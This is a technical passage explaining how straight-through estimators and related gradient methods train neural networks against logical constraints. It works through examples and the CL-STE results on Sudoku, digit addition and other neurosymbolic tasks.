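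Softmax outputs have a fixed sum, so they cannot all rise together. This prevents the oscillation but can also prevent learning. In the earlier example, the classes have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and all are false after thresholding. The masked gradient pushes the three outputs up equally, and these pushes cancel in the softmax, so the scores don't change and the clause stays violated. The soft violation count for "exactly one" has derivatives that differ between the classes, so descent on it does change the scores, raising that of the most likely class and lowering that of the least likely.

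The atom that wins the tie need not be the correct one. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) discusses a theorem by Zombori and colleagues about softmax classifiers trained on examples with several acceptable answers. The loss is minus the logarithm of the acceptable answers' total probability. Training pushes up each acceptable answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the acceptable answer that starts with the highest probability gains most and eventually takes nearly all the probability. Its initial lead may come only from the random starting weights. The proof covers a single linear layer followed by a softmax, but experiments show the effect in deep networks too.

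Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires reproduced it with a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. They represented each lamp by an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 and trained a network with a four-way softmax over the possible combinations. The labels showed only whether a combination was allowed. Over 20 runs, one of the three allowed combinations came to dominate, regardless of which allowed combination the images showed. Giving each lamp its own network with a sigmoid output prevented this.

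## Passing gradients through a true-or-false threshold

A straight-through estimator (STE) keeps the threshold when computing the loss, but computes the gradient as if the threshold were a smoother function. One training step on the violation count looks like this, with z for the scores, x for the outputs and v for the truth values:

```
x = sigmoid(z)                      # outputs between 0 and 1
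v = 1 where x >= 0.5, otherwise 0   # binarise
v = 1 for every known fact
loss = U(v)                         # number of violated clauses

g_v = derivative of U at v          # ordinary calculus on the polynomial
g_x = g_v, but 0 for known facts    # the straight-through step
g_z = g_x * x * (1 - x)             # derivative of the sigmoid
```

In the running example, a is known to be true and the outputs for b and c are 0.1 and 0.9. The assignment is (1, 0, 1), so the loss is 1, and the derivative of U is −1 with respect to b and 0 with respect to c. The chain rule would multiply both by the threshold's derivative, which is zero. The STE multiplies by 1 instead, so the gradient is −1 for the output b and −0.09 for its score. Each descent step raises b slightly, but the assignment and the loss stay the same until b reaches 0.5.

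Programmers often get this effect by computing x + (v − x) and telling the software to treat v − x as a constant. The sum equals v, but its derivative with respect to x is 1.

### Origins and variants

*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the straight-through estimator (STE) to the perceptron, a single-layer classifier from the 1950s whose learning rule ignores the threshold in the same way. According to *AdaSTE* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton presented the STE in a 2012 video lecture and credited it to Alex Krizhevsky. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) named it. BinaryConnect (Courbariaux and colleagues, 2015) used it to train networks with binary weights. The method stores a real number for each weight, computes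 the loss with the binarised version and uses the gradient to update the real number.

Accounts differ on what Hinton proposed. Yin and colleagues write that he treated the threshold as the identity function and that Bengio and colleagues introduced a version with the sigmoid's derivative. Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020) write in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks* that Hinton instead sampled the binary values and used the derivative of their probability, and that Bengio and colleagues wrongly attributed the identity version to him. The abstract by Bengio and colleagues fits the second account because it describes copying the gradient past the sigmoid as well as the threshold. Copying it past both would give b's score in the running example a derivative of −1 instead of −0.09.

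The identity STE uses a replacement derivative of 1 everywhere. The saturated STE uses 1 when the threshold's input is between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, so inputs far from the threshold get no gradient. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses the saturated version for hidden units. Yang and colleagues apply their threshold to probabilities, which are always within this range, so the two versions give the same gradient. The versions differ when the threshold is applied to raw scores, and on some constraint tasks the difference in accuracy is large.

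### What the copied derivative is a gradient of

Yang and colleagues relate the STE to a function that really does have a slope of 1. They add a sawtooth with very small teeth to the threshold b(x):

$$\tilde b^K(x) = b(x) + \frac{Kx - \lfloor Kx \rfloor}{K}$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With K = 100, the added term repeatedly rises from 0 to 0.01 with a slope of 1, then drops back to 0. Yang and colleagues prove that as K grows, the function's value converges to that of the threshold function, while its slope, wherever it is defined, stays at 1, the same as the identity STE's derivative.

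They suggest that this helps explain why the STE works, but it cannot explain why the slope should be 1. Their convergence proof still holds if the teeth are multiplied by any bounded function. Multiplying them by −1 gives a sawtooth that converges to the same threshold but has a slope of −1, which would push every atom the wrong way. The better reason for a positive slope is that the threshold rises from 0 to 1 overall.

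Yin and colleagues call the result of the modified chain rule a coarse gradient, and note that it is generally not the gradient of any function. A single clause (p, or q) is enough to show the problem. Start with both outputs at 0.4 and add up the changes that the copied derivatives predict around a closed loop:

- Raising p to 0.8 while q is false predicts a change of −0.4.
- Raising q to 0.6 while p is true predicts no change.
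- Lowering p back to 0.4 while q is true predicts no change.
- Lowering q back to 0.4 while p is false predicts a change of +0.2.

The outputs are back where they started, but the predicted changes add up to −0.2. They would add up to zero for a continuous function, so the copied derivative cannot be the gradient of any continuous function.

A clause with a single literal does have a matching function. With the mask, the copied derivative for the clause (p) is −1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is above it, which is the derivative of max(0, 0.5 − p).

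Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, proves a similar result for a whole network. The network has one layer of binary hidden units with fixed output weights, its trained weights start at zero, and its loss stops pushing once an answer is correct by a set margin. Under the identity STE, every hidden unit's weights remain a multiple of one shared vector u. If the network is wide enough for its outputs to reach the margin, each training step is exactly a subgradient step (a gradient step that allows for kinks) on the convex loss

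$$\max(0,\, -y\,u^\top x)$$

where x is now the network's input and y is its label, +1 or −1. This makes it possible to bound the error on new data. With n training examples and n² steps, the expected excess of this loss over the best achievable value falls in proportion to 1/√n. But the shared vector also makes the network a linear classifier, so the result does not extend to deep networks.

### Sampling the atoms

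The copied derivative is easier to interpret if random draws replace the fixed threshold. If each atom is independently true with probability x, the expected number of violations is the soft violation count U(x). The task is then to estimate the gradient of U from a single draw v.

If no clause repeats an atom, U is multilinear. Its derivative for one atom is a sum of products, with plus or minus signs, of the other atoms' degrees of falsity. At a draw, each degree is 0 or 1, and its average over draws is the soft value. Because the draws are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages, so

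$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial U}{\partial v_i}(v)\right] = \frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The copied derivative is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of U, meaning that it equals the gradient on average, though not on single draws. In the running example, the derivative for b is −c. Since c is drawn as true with probability 0.9, the copied derivative averages −0.9, the same as the soft count's derivative. The derivative for c is −b, which averages −0.1.

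This is a special case of a result by Shekhovtsov and Yanush. They start from an exact estimator that compares the loss at a sample with the loss after flipping each binary value. Computing every flip can take too much computation, so the STE approximates each difference with a derivative. This approximation, its only one, is exact when the loss is linear in each value. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (Pervez, 2018) likewise attributes the usual bias to the loss normally being a neural network rather than a multilinear polynomial. A clause count is a multilinear polynomial, so the approximation is exact for it.

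The copied derivative depends on the loss's formula as well as its values at 0 and 1. Shekhovtsov and Yanush give the example of the loss x², where x is always −1 or +1. The loss is always 1, so the true gradient is zero, but the copied derivative usually has a non-zero average. Repeating a literal in a clause causes the same problem. Kim and colleagues repeat literals to bring short clauses up to a fixed length, which turns (p or q) into (p or q or q). The two clauses mean the same, but the loss for the second contains the square of q's degree of falsity. This makes the copied derivative for q twice as large when q is false and zero when q is true. On average it is 2(1 − q) times the correct value, which is right only at q = 0.5.

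The draws must also be independent. Drawing a single class from a softmax always satisfies the constraint "exactly one", so the true gradient of the expected violation count is zero. But the copied derivative for each class averages 1 minus twice its probability. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so gradient descent raises the score of the most likely class even though the constraint is not violated.

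In deep networks of binary units, the straight-through estimator (STE) approximates the gradient at every layer, so errors can build up. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the STE for these networks by linearising at each layer. A constraint loss on an ordinary network avoids this build-up because the outputs pass through a threshold only once, after the last layer.

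### Fixed thresholds and masks

With independent atoms, a threshold of 0.5 picks the most likely assignment. This removes the noise but biases the estimate. An example is the pair of clauses (p, or q, or r, or s) and (not p, or t), with outputs of 0.4 for q, r and s and 0.6 for t. The derivative of the soft count with respect to p is −0.6³ + 0.4 = 0.184, so descent should lower p. The threshold makes q, r and s false and t true, so the copied derivative is −1 and descent raises p.

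The error shrinks as the outputs become more confident. In this example, the copied derivative is between −1 and 1 at every assignment. If it is −1 at the thresholded assignment, and that assignment has a probability above one half, the average over draws must be negative. The probability that q, r, s and t all match their thresholded values is only 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. If the outputs were 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, the probability would be about 0.66 and thresholding would give the right sign. Shekhovtsov and Yanush prove a general condition of this kind.

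The mask adds a different bias, which is easiest to see with sampled atoms. Without the mask, a clause pushes an atom whenever all the clause's other literals are false. With the mask, the atom's own literal must also be false, so the clause's expected push is multiplied by the probability that this literal is false. The push keeps its direction but shrinks most when the literal is probably true. In the running example, c's average derivative shrinks in magnitude from −0.1 to −0.01, while b's hardly changes, from −0.90 to −0.89.

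The total over several clauses can still change sign. Suppose the clauses that contain p as a positive literal push it up with a total strength of A, and those that contain "not p" push it down with a total strength of B. The average derivatives are

$$\text{unmasked: } B - A \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } pB - (1-p)A$$

If A = 0.3 and B = 0.2, the unmasked derivative is −0.1 and descent raises p to 1. The masked derivative is negative below p = 0.6, zero at 0.6 and positive above it, so descent moves p towards 0.6 and leaves it between true and false as long as the other outputs stay the same. Yang and colleagues combine the mask with a fixed threshold, so their gradient has both biases.

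### When training with an STE converges

Yin and colleagues gave the first proof that STE training can reduce the loss in a network with two trainable layers. Their network had binary hidden units and random Gaussian inputs, and the labels came from another network of the same form. They compared three replacement derivatives, taken from the identity function (1 everywhere), the ReLU function (1 for positive inputs, 0 for negative ones) and a clipped ReLU (1 for inputs between 0 and 1, 0 elsewhere).

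When the derivative of the ReLU or clipped ReLU replaces the threshold's derivative, the average coarse gradient never points against the true gradient of the expected loss. If the steps are small enough and the hidden layer's weights stay away from zero, the loss falls steadily and training converges to a saddle or a local minimum. With the identity's derivative, the average coarse gradient also never points against the true gradient, but it does not vanish at some local minima, so training can approach such a minimum and then move away as the loss rises.

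They found the same instability when they trained a deeper network, the image classifier ResNet-20, with hidden values rounded to four bits. It reached 91.2% accuracy with the clipped ReLU as the STE, 86.6% with the ReLU and 54.2% with the identity. When they restarted training from the clipped ReLU and ReLU solutions, using the identity STE and a tiny step size, the loss and error rose significantly within 20 passes through the data.

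These findings concern thresholds inside a network, so they do not apply directly to a threshold on its outputs. In both cases, though, training stays at a solution only if the gradient is zero there. The masked gradient satisfies this condition because it is zero whenever every clause holds.

The proof by Yin and colleagues also assumes unlimited data. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) studies a two-layer network with binary weights and hidden units, trained on a finite set of examples. For n-dimensional Gaussian inputs, on the order of n² examples are enough for the weights averaged over training to converge to the optimum, but the final weights need on the order of n⁴ examples to converge. With noisy labels, the binary weights repeatedly reach the exact optimum and leave it, so stopping at an arbitrary step can miss a solution that training has already found. In the paper's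 experiments, the guarantees failed for some non-Gaussian input distributions.

### Gumbel-softmax and REINFORCE

Other estimators also draw discrete values but compute the gradient differently. Jang and colleagues (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, add noise from the Gumbel distribution to the scores and choose the class with the highest noisy score. This selects each class with exactly its softmax probability. The straight-through version uses the chosen class to compute the loss. For the gradient, it divides the noisy scores by a temperature τ and uses the derivative of their softmax.

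For independent true-or-false atoms and a multilinear count, this estimator's average gradient for each atom has the right sign but the wrong size. An atom's copied derivative depends only on the other atoms' draws, while its own noise affects only the factor that replaces x(1 − x). That factor is always positive, but at an output of 0.5 and a temperature of 1 it averages 1/6 instead of the correct 1/4. Lowering the temperature brings this average closer to the correct value but makes the factor close to zero in most draws and very large in a few, up to 25 at τ = 0.01. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off in simulations. Low temperatures gave extremely variable estimates, while at τ = 1 the estimates varied little but their average drifted away from the true gradient as the simulation ran longer.

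REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator, needs only the value of the loss. Bengio and colleagues prove that for a binary unit it gives an unbiased estimate of the derivative with respect to the score:

$$(v_i - x_i)\,L(v)$$

It works for any loss, including one computed by a program with no derivatives, but it is noisy. The table compares the estimators in the running example when a is known to be true and no mask is used. It gives the average derivative with respect to each score, followed by the standard deviation between draws.

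| Method | b: average | b: deviation | c: average | c: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft values | −0.081 | 0 | −0.009 | 0 |
| STE, fixed threshold | −0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STE, sampled atoms | −0.081 | 0.027 | −0.009 | 0.027 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | −0.094 | 0.082 | −0.010 | 0.040 |
| REINFORCE | −0.081 | 0.103 | −0.009 | 0.298 |

REINFORCE gets noisier as the constraint grows, because it multiplies by the whole violation count. If 20 unrelated clauses were also violated, its deviation for c would rise to about 6.3, while the STE's would stay at 0.027, because clauses without c don't affect c's copied derivative. Subtracting a baseline from the loss removes part of this noise. *MuProp* (2015) subtracts a linear approximation of the loss and adds a correction that keeps the estimate unbiased. It significantly outperformed the STE on some tasks, though those losses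 were neural networks, for which the STE is biased.

The bias of the plain STE can worsen training with such losses. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) trained networks to compress images of digits into discrete codes and reconstruct the images from those codes. Of the seven estimators they tried, the plain STE had the worst training loss at all six code sizes. At one size, its loss was 136.7, compared with 99.8 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 98.1 for their own estimator. All seven need only one evaluation of the loss per draw, but those that average over extra Gumbel noise, including theirs, run about three times slower. Wang and Bui conclude that low bias matters more in small problems and low variance matters more in large ones.

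### When soft values are enough

When the penalty counts violated clauses and the atoms are independent, soft values give the exact gradient of the expected count, while the sampled STE gives a noisy estimate of it using about the same amount of computation. Soft values are therefore the better choice for reducing the expected number of violations.

Kim and colleagues object that soft values misrepresent the logic. In their example, the clause "p or q" is satisfied to degree 0.75 when both outputs are 0.5, which they call an overestimate. But 0.75 is the probability that at least one of two independent atoms is true when each has a probability of 0.5, so it is misleading only if read as the truth value of a particular assignment.

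Discrete values are still useful when the thresholded assignment matters, because a masked STE passes no more gradient once that assignment satisfies every clause. They are also necessary if a later step, such as a program that takes the atoms as input, accepts only true or false.

Sampling noise can help descent leave the saddle at p = q = 0.5 when exactly one of the two atoms must be true. At the saddle, the copied derivative for each atom is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and when the draws for p and q differ, descent moves the outputs in opposite directions.

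## A full constraint loss with known facts, and its test results

The masked gradient doesn't account for what can be deduced from the known facts, and it does nothing to keep satisfied clauses satisfied. Yang and colleagues added a term to address each problem in their full method, CL-STE (Constraint Loss via Straight-Through Estimator), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. CL-STE works for any constraint in CNF, and they tested it on tasks ranging from adding handwritten digits to solving Sudoku puzzles.

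### Clauses, facts and predictions as arrays

CL-STE stores the clauses in a matrix C with one row per clause and one column per atom. An entry is 1 if the clause contains the atom as a positive literal, −1 if it contains the negative literal, and 0 if it contains neither. In the running example, with columns for a, b and c, the clauses (not a, or not b, or c) and (not a, or b) become

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

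The fact vector f has a 1 for every atom that the input or label fixes to true and a 0 for every other atom. Since a is the only known fact here, f = (1, 0, 0). The truth assignment v combines the facts with the binarised outputs b(x):

$$v = f + (1-f)\odot b(x)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For a known fact, 1 − f is zero, so the network's output for that atom does not affect v and receives no gradient from the clauses. With the outputs (0.3, 0.1, 0.9), v is (1, 0, 1).

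The fact vector can record that an atom is true, but not that it is false. In one test task, the network receives several images and a label for whether a certain digit appears among them. Yang and colleagues use separate atoms for "the digit appears" and "the digit does not appear", so the vector can record either answer as a 1.

### Three terms and a bound on the scores

Let uᵢ be the value of clause i at the assignment v, which is 1 if v violates the clause and 0 otherwise. The constraint loss is the sum of three terms:

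$$L_{\text{deduce}} = \sum_i d_i u_i \qquad L_{\text{unsat}} = \frac1m \sum_i s_i u_i \qquad L_{\text{sat}} = \frac1m \sum_i (1-s_i)\,k_i$$

The indicators dᵢ and sᵢ are 0 or 1, and the gradient calculation treats them as constants.

In the deduction term, dᵢ = 1 for each clause in which the known facts make all literals but one false. The remaining literal must then be true, whatever the network predicts. In the running example, this applies to (not a, or b), where a is true, so b must be true.

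The violated-clause term has sᵢ = 1 for each clause that v violates. Its value is the fraction of clauses violated, and its gradient is the masked gradient.

The satisfied-clause term is always zero, so it affects training only through its gradient. For each literal in a satisfied clause, kᵢ adds the literal's degree of falsity if the literal is true and its degree of truth if it is false. Both quantities are zero at 0/1 values, but each grows if the atom moves away from its current value, so the derivative holds the atom in place.

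With the identity STE, the derivatives for an atom that is not a known fact are:

| Term | Derivative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | −c if c clauses force the atom to be true, +c if c clauses force it to be false | Follow what the facts imply |
| Violated clauses | (c₂ − c₁)/m | Repair violated clauses |
| Satisfied clauses | −c₃/m if the atom is true, +c₃/m if it is false | Keep the atom's present value |

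As before, c₁ counts the violated clauses that contain the atom as a positive literal, and c₂ counts those that contain it as a negative literal. The new term, c₃, counts the satisfied clauses that contain the atom in either form.

Yang and colleagues add up the deductions but average the other two terms so that the deductions always prevail. Together, the averaged terms could oppose a deduction with a strength of 1 only if every clause in the constraint opposed it, but the clause that gave the deduction always agrees with it. So if the clauses and facts are consistent, the total derivative has the same sign as the deduction term's derivative whenever that derivative is not zero.

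The deduction term also lacks a mask, so it keeps pushing after its clause holds. At an assignment that satisfies every clause, all the non-zero derivatives push atoms further towards the values they already have. This keeps the solution stable, but it also drives the scores towards extreme values, where later corrections barely register. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues add a fourth loss, the average of the squared scores:

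$$L_{\text{bound}} = \frac1n \sum_j z_j^2$$

Here n is the number of scores. The derivative for each score is 2z/n, which pulls it back towards zero.

### The terms in the running example

At the assignment (1, 0, 1), v violates (not a, or b) and satisfies (not a, or not b, or c). The derivatives with respect to the outputs are:

| Term | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violated clauses | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
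| Satisfied clauses | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Total | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

The effects of the violated clause and the satisfied clause on b cancel, so only the deduction changes b, and gradient descent raises it. Only the satisfied clause affects c, and it strengthens the prediction that c is true.

The push of +1/2 on b protects the clause (not a, or not b, or c) unnecessarily. Atom c already satisfies the clause, so raising b would break nothing. The break score would therefore be 0, but c₃ is 1 because it includes every satisfied clause that contains the atom. The masked gradient lacks a break score, and the satisfied-clause term supplies only a crude one that is usually too high.

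Deduction also goes only one step. The facts imply c, since a forces b, and a and b together force c. But b is a conclusion, not a known fact, so the deduction term does not raise c. This matters when c starts out false. Suppose b starts at 0.1 and c at 0.2, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the total derivative, with outputs limited to the range from 0 to 1. While b is false, the clause (not a, or not b, or c) holds, and the satisfied-clause term wrongly lowers c. After four steps, b has reached 0.5 and c has fallen to 0. The violated clause then starts to raise c, which reaches 0.5 after ten more steps. The full loss therefore takes 14 steps, while the averaged masked gradient alone would need 20 from the same start.

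The bound determines how confident the outputs become. Yang and colleagues use a bound weight of 0.1 for Sudoku. With that weight, sigmoid outputs and no data loss, descent from (0.3, 0.1, 0.9) settles with b at about 0.91 and c at about 0.78. Atom b ends higher because both the deduction and two satisfied clauses support it.

### How the pushes add up in Sudoku

A Sudoku solution fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The encoding has 729 atoms, one for each digit in each cell. A rule such as "exactly one cell in the top row contains a 5" covers nine atoms. It needs one clause to require that at least one of them is true, and 36 mutual-exclusion clauses to prevent any two from both being true. Rows, columns and boxes have 81 rules each, for a total of 243 rules and 8,991 clauses.

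This count leaves out the rule that each cell contains exactly one digit. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues call the box rules optional because the softmax already enforces them, but their softmax runs over the nine digits of a single cell, so that reason applies to the cell rule instead. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) confirms that the 8,991 clauses encode rows, columns and boxes. The softmax enforces the cell rule only in part, because a cell can still have no digit after thresholding.

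Every atom belongs to one row rule, one column rule and one box rule. It appears in the long clause and eight of the pairs of each rule, which makes 27 clauses. When an atom's digit is missing from its row, column and box in the current assignment, all three long clauses fail, and the violated-clause term pushes the atom up by 3/m, where m is 8,991. The other 24 clauses hold because the atom is false, and the satisfied-clause term pushes it down by 24/m. The net push is downward by 21/m, or about 0.0023.

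No false atom can have more than three violated clauses, so these two terms together push every false atom down, even if the solution requires it to be true. They also tend to preserve the network's mistakes. If the network predicts a 5 in two cells that share a row but not a box, each atom is in one violated clause and 26 satisfied ones. The net derivative is −25/m, which makes both predictions more confident. An atom predicted true would have to be in at least 14 violated clauses before the terms pushed it down.

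The deduction term corrects the network when a prediction conflicts with a digit printed in the puzzle. If a row shows a 5, the facts falsify one literal of each mutual-exclusion clause that pairs it with another cell, so the other cell cannot contain a 5. Each such clause pushes down the atom for a 5 in that other cell with a strength of 1, hundreds of times more than the averaged terms. The deduction term never applies to the long clauses because they contain nine positive literals, so it can rule digits out but cannot directly raise a digit's predicted value.

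For a digit that the network has not yet chosen, then, every push from all three terms is downward. Training can still raise the right digit because the softmax passes on only the differences between the digits in a cell. If gₖ is the derivative for digit k's output, the derivative for its score is

$$x_k\Big(g_k - \sum_j x_j g_j\Big)$$

Suppose an empty cell starts with a probability of 1/9 for each digit, and the printed digits rule out seven of the nine once each. If we ignore the much smaller averaged terms, the loss derivative with respect to probability is 1 for each of those seven digits and 0 for the other two, so the average is 7/9. The derivative with respect to the score is then about +0.025 for each excluded digit and −0.086 for each remaining one. Gradient descent therefore lowers the probabilities of the seven excluded digits and raises those of the other two equally. If the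 printed digits excluded eight, the ninth would gain all the probability that the others lost.

CL-STE therefore trains the network mainly to eliminate digits that a printed digit rules out. It helps little with longer chains of reasoning or with two conflicting predictions.

### Solving Sudoku without seeing solutions

The Sudoku experiment used a convolutional network, a type of network built for images, that Park had designed in 2018. The training set was 80% of a collection of 70,000 puzzles, with an average of 43 printed digits each. Yang and colleagues compared CL-STE with training on solutions and with NeurASP, an earlier system that passes network outputs to a logic program and calls a solver to list the solutions during training. The accuracy is the share of test puzzles that the network solved completely:

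| Training | Solutions shown | All cells at once | One cell at a time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Yes | 0.94% | 23.3% | 163 |
| NeurASP | No | 1.69% | 66.5% | 13,230 |
| CL-STE | No | 2.38% | 93.7% | 813 |

In the one-cell-at-a-time procedure, the network fills in the most probable digit anywhere on the board, then receives the updated puzzle as input for the next round. The gap between 2.38% and 93.7% is consistent with the analysis of the gradient. A network that has learned only to eliminate digits can fill the easy cells of a puzzle, but it can't fill every cell at once. Repeating the procedure lets it fill harder cells, because the network treats each new digit as a printed one in the next round.

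This also suggests that the network should do worse on puzzles that need more than elimination. The same network, trained without solutions, solved 27.37% of a harder collection in which each puzzle has 17 to 34 printed digits. SATNet, a network layer that contains a relaxed satisfiability solver and learns the rules from solved puzzles, solved 67.78% of the easier collection and 6.76% of the harder one.

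The 93.7% result comes from using the network and the repeated procedure together. When the network filled all the cells at once, more than 97% of its boards were wrong, so the constraint loss did not produce a network whose direct output obeys the rules.

### Which terms earned the improvement

Yang and colleagues ran an ablation study on a public graph network for Sudoku, adding the losses step by step. A graph network passes messages between connected nodes, which here are cells that share a row, column or box. This one had 81 nodes and eight rounds of messages. It was trained on solved puzzles, so the constraint losses were added to an ordinary data loss.

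In training runs of 20 passes through 30,000 puzzles, each part of CL-STE improved test accuracy. Most of the gain came from the deduction term together with the score bound, which the deduction term needed to keep the scores in range. The violated-clause and satisfied-clause terms added less, which makes sense given the strengths of the pushes in Sudoku.

Yang and colleagues also tried a much simpler penalty. For each digit in each row, column and box, it adds up the nine cells' probabilities of holding that digit and squares the difference between the sum and 1. After 60 passes over 60,000 puzzles, this penalty improved accuracy more than CL-STE did. They explain that CL-STE mostly provides the one-step deduction, which a graph network can eventually learn from enough solutions.

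The sum-to-one penalty doesn't measure whether a board obeys the rules. If every digit in every cell has a probability of 1/9, all the sums equal 1 and the penalty is zero, but thresholding leaves the whole board blank. The penalty helped because the labels already supplied the correct digits. Without labels, a network could bring the penalty to zero by giving this uniform answer.

### Digit addition

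In the addition task, the network receives two images of handwritten digits, and the label gives only their sum. The encoding has 19 atoms for the possible sums and 100 for the possible pairs of digits. Each sum has one clause, such as (not sum 1, or pair 0–1, or pair 1–0). The output for a pair is the product of the two digits' softmax probabilities.

The terms balance differently here than in Sudoku because each pair appears in exactly one clause. If the sum is 5 and no pair is true yet, the violated clause pushes its six pairs up by 1/19, and the satisfied clauses push the other 94 pairs down by 1/19. Neither term swamps the other. For the first image, the resulting derivative for a digit i from 0 to 5 is

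$$\frac{1 - 2\,x^{(2)}_{5-i}}{19}$$

where the x is the probability that the second image shows 5 − i. For the digits 6 to 9 the derivative is 1/19. The softmax passes on the differences, so descent favours a digit more when its partner looks more likely. The deduction term applies only to the sums 0 and 18, each of which has a single possible pair. Those examples act as direct labels for the digits 0 and 9.

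Yang and colleagues compared CL-STE with NeurASP and with DeepProbLog, which builds an arithmetic circuit for each training example to compute the probability of its label. All three trained the same network on a single pass through the data, and the accuracy is for recognising individual digits, not for predicting the sum:

| Numbers to add | CL-STE | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 97.48%, 22 s | 97.87%, 292 s | 98.36%, 2,565 s |
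| Two digits each | 98.12%, 92 s | 97.85%, 1,682 s | 97.57%, 22,699 s |
| Three digits each | 97.78%, 402 s | over 24 hours | over 24 hours |

On single-digit addition, CL-STE was about 13 times faster than NeurASP and 117 times faster than DeepProbLog, but slightly less accurate than both. Part of the speed comes from processing 16 examples together on a graphics processor, which the other two systems did not support. The speed advantage grows with longer numbers, but the arrays also grow. Two-digit addition already needs 10,199 atoms because the encoding lists every combination of four digits.

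CL-STE was faster on some tasks, but it was slower than NeurASP on one where the network had to recognise handwritten operators (+, − and ×) from the results of applying them. Both systems classified every operator correctly, but CL-STE took 112 seconds and NeurASP took 47.

### Thresholding probabilities or scores

The choice of threshold and STE made little difference on some tasks and a great deal on others. Its largest effect was in the task, described above, where the label tells only whether a given digit appears in a set of images. With five images per set, Yang and colleagues measured these digit accuracies:

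| Threshold applied to | STE | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Identity | 51.1% | 24.9 |
| Raw scores | Saturated | 88.0% | 7.1 |
| Probabilities | Identity | 95.0% | 0.5 |

The improvement from 51.1% to 88.0% with the saturated STE is consistent with the instability that Yin and colleagues found in the identity version. Thresholding probabilities instead of raw scores did even better. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap between an output and its binarised value, which shrinks as the network becomes more accurate. A softmax also prevents multiple digits from being true for the same image, whereas with raw scores the network must learn this restriction from the loss.

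NeuroLog, another system that combines networks with logic programs, reached 93.9% on this task but took 682 seconds, compared with 49 for CL-STE. DeepProbLog and NeurASP did not finish in 24 hours.

### Adding constraints to labelled data

For harder puzzles, Yang and colleagues used the recurrent relational network, a graph network for Sudoku that runs 32 rounds of message passing. They trained it on 30,000 solved puzzles, then added the constraint losses, and then added 30,000 unsolved puzzles. Each addition raised accuracy on 1,000 test puzzles, and the last version did about as well as a network trained on 60,000 solved puzzles without constraint losses. With only 10,000 solved puzzles, accuracy kept rising as the number of unsolved puzzles grew from 10,000 to 70,000.

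These runs do not isolate the effect of CL-STE because they also used the sum-to-one penalty. Yang and colleagues applied the CL-STE loss only to the output of the first round of messages, so that the network would learn to deduce digits in one round, but they applied the sum-to-one penalty to the output of all 32 rounds. Given the ablation with 60,000 puzzles, the sum-to-one penalty may account for much of the improvement.

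The constraint in the shortest-path task covers only part of the problem. The network must select the edges of the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid from which 8 of the 24 edges have been removed at random. The 120 clauses require exactly one selected edge at each end of the path. They do not require the edges to connect or the path to be short, so the network has to learn this from the labels. CL-STE reached about the same accuracy as NeurASP in a tenth of the time. Its training took 179 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for training on the labels alone. Yang and colleagues reduced the constraint loss's weight to 0.2 so that it would not override the labels.

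CL-STE has little advantage when the constraint is small enough for exact methods. Semantic loss, which uses the exact probability of satisfying the constraint, easily handles the rule "exactly one of ten classes". With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, semantic loss reached 85.3% accuracy and CL-STE 84.4%. On images of clothing, semantic loss reached 70.0% and CL-STE 71.0%. Training took 12 minutes with semantic loss and 10 with CL-STE. All these differences are small compared with the variation between runs or between implementations.

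### From clauses to counts

Yang, Ishay and Lee replaced the clause matrix in 2023. For Sudoku, that matrix has about 6.6 million entries, 99.7% of them zero. Applying it to all 32 rounds of the recurrent relational network raised the training time per pass through the data from 120 to 3,796 seconds, while applying it to only the first round raised the time to 211 seconds.

Their new loss does not need clauses. It binarises the outputs, counts how many of a rule's atoms are true, and squares the difference between this count and the required number n:

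$$L = \Big(\sum_j b(x_j) - n\Big)^2$$

With the identity STE, the derivative for each atom is twice the difference. Training with this loss on all 32 rounds took 122 seconds per pass, hardly more than training without it. The loss also handles rules such as "exactly two of these", which can take a very large number of clauses to write.

The gradient of the count loss also differs from CL-STE's. If a digit is missing from its row, column and box, each of the three counts is 0 instead of 1, so each rule pushes the digit's atom up with a strength of 2, for a total of 6. If the digit already appears once in the row, the row rule adds no push and the total falls to 4. The softmax passes on this difference, so the count loss favours digits that are still missing without a separate deduction term. The loss also pushes down two equal digits in one row, whereas CL-STE would strengthen both. The gradient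 is zero once every rule holds. The problem of equal pushes remains, because the loss raises all nine atoms of an empty rule together.

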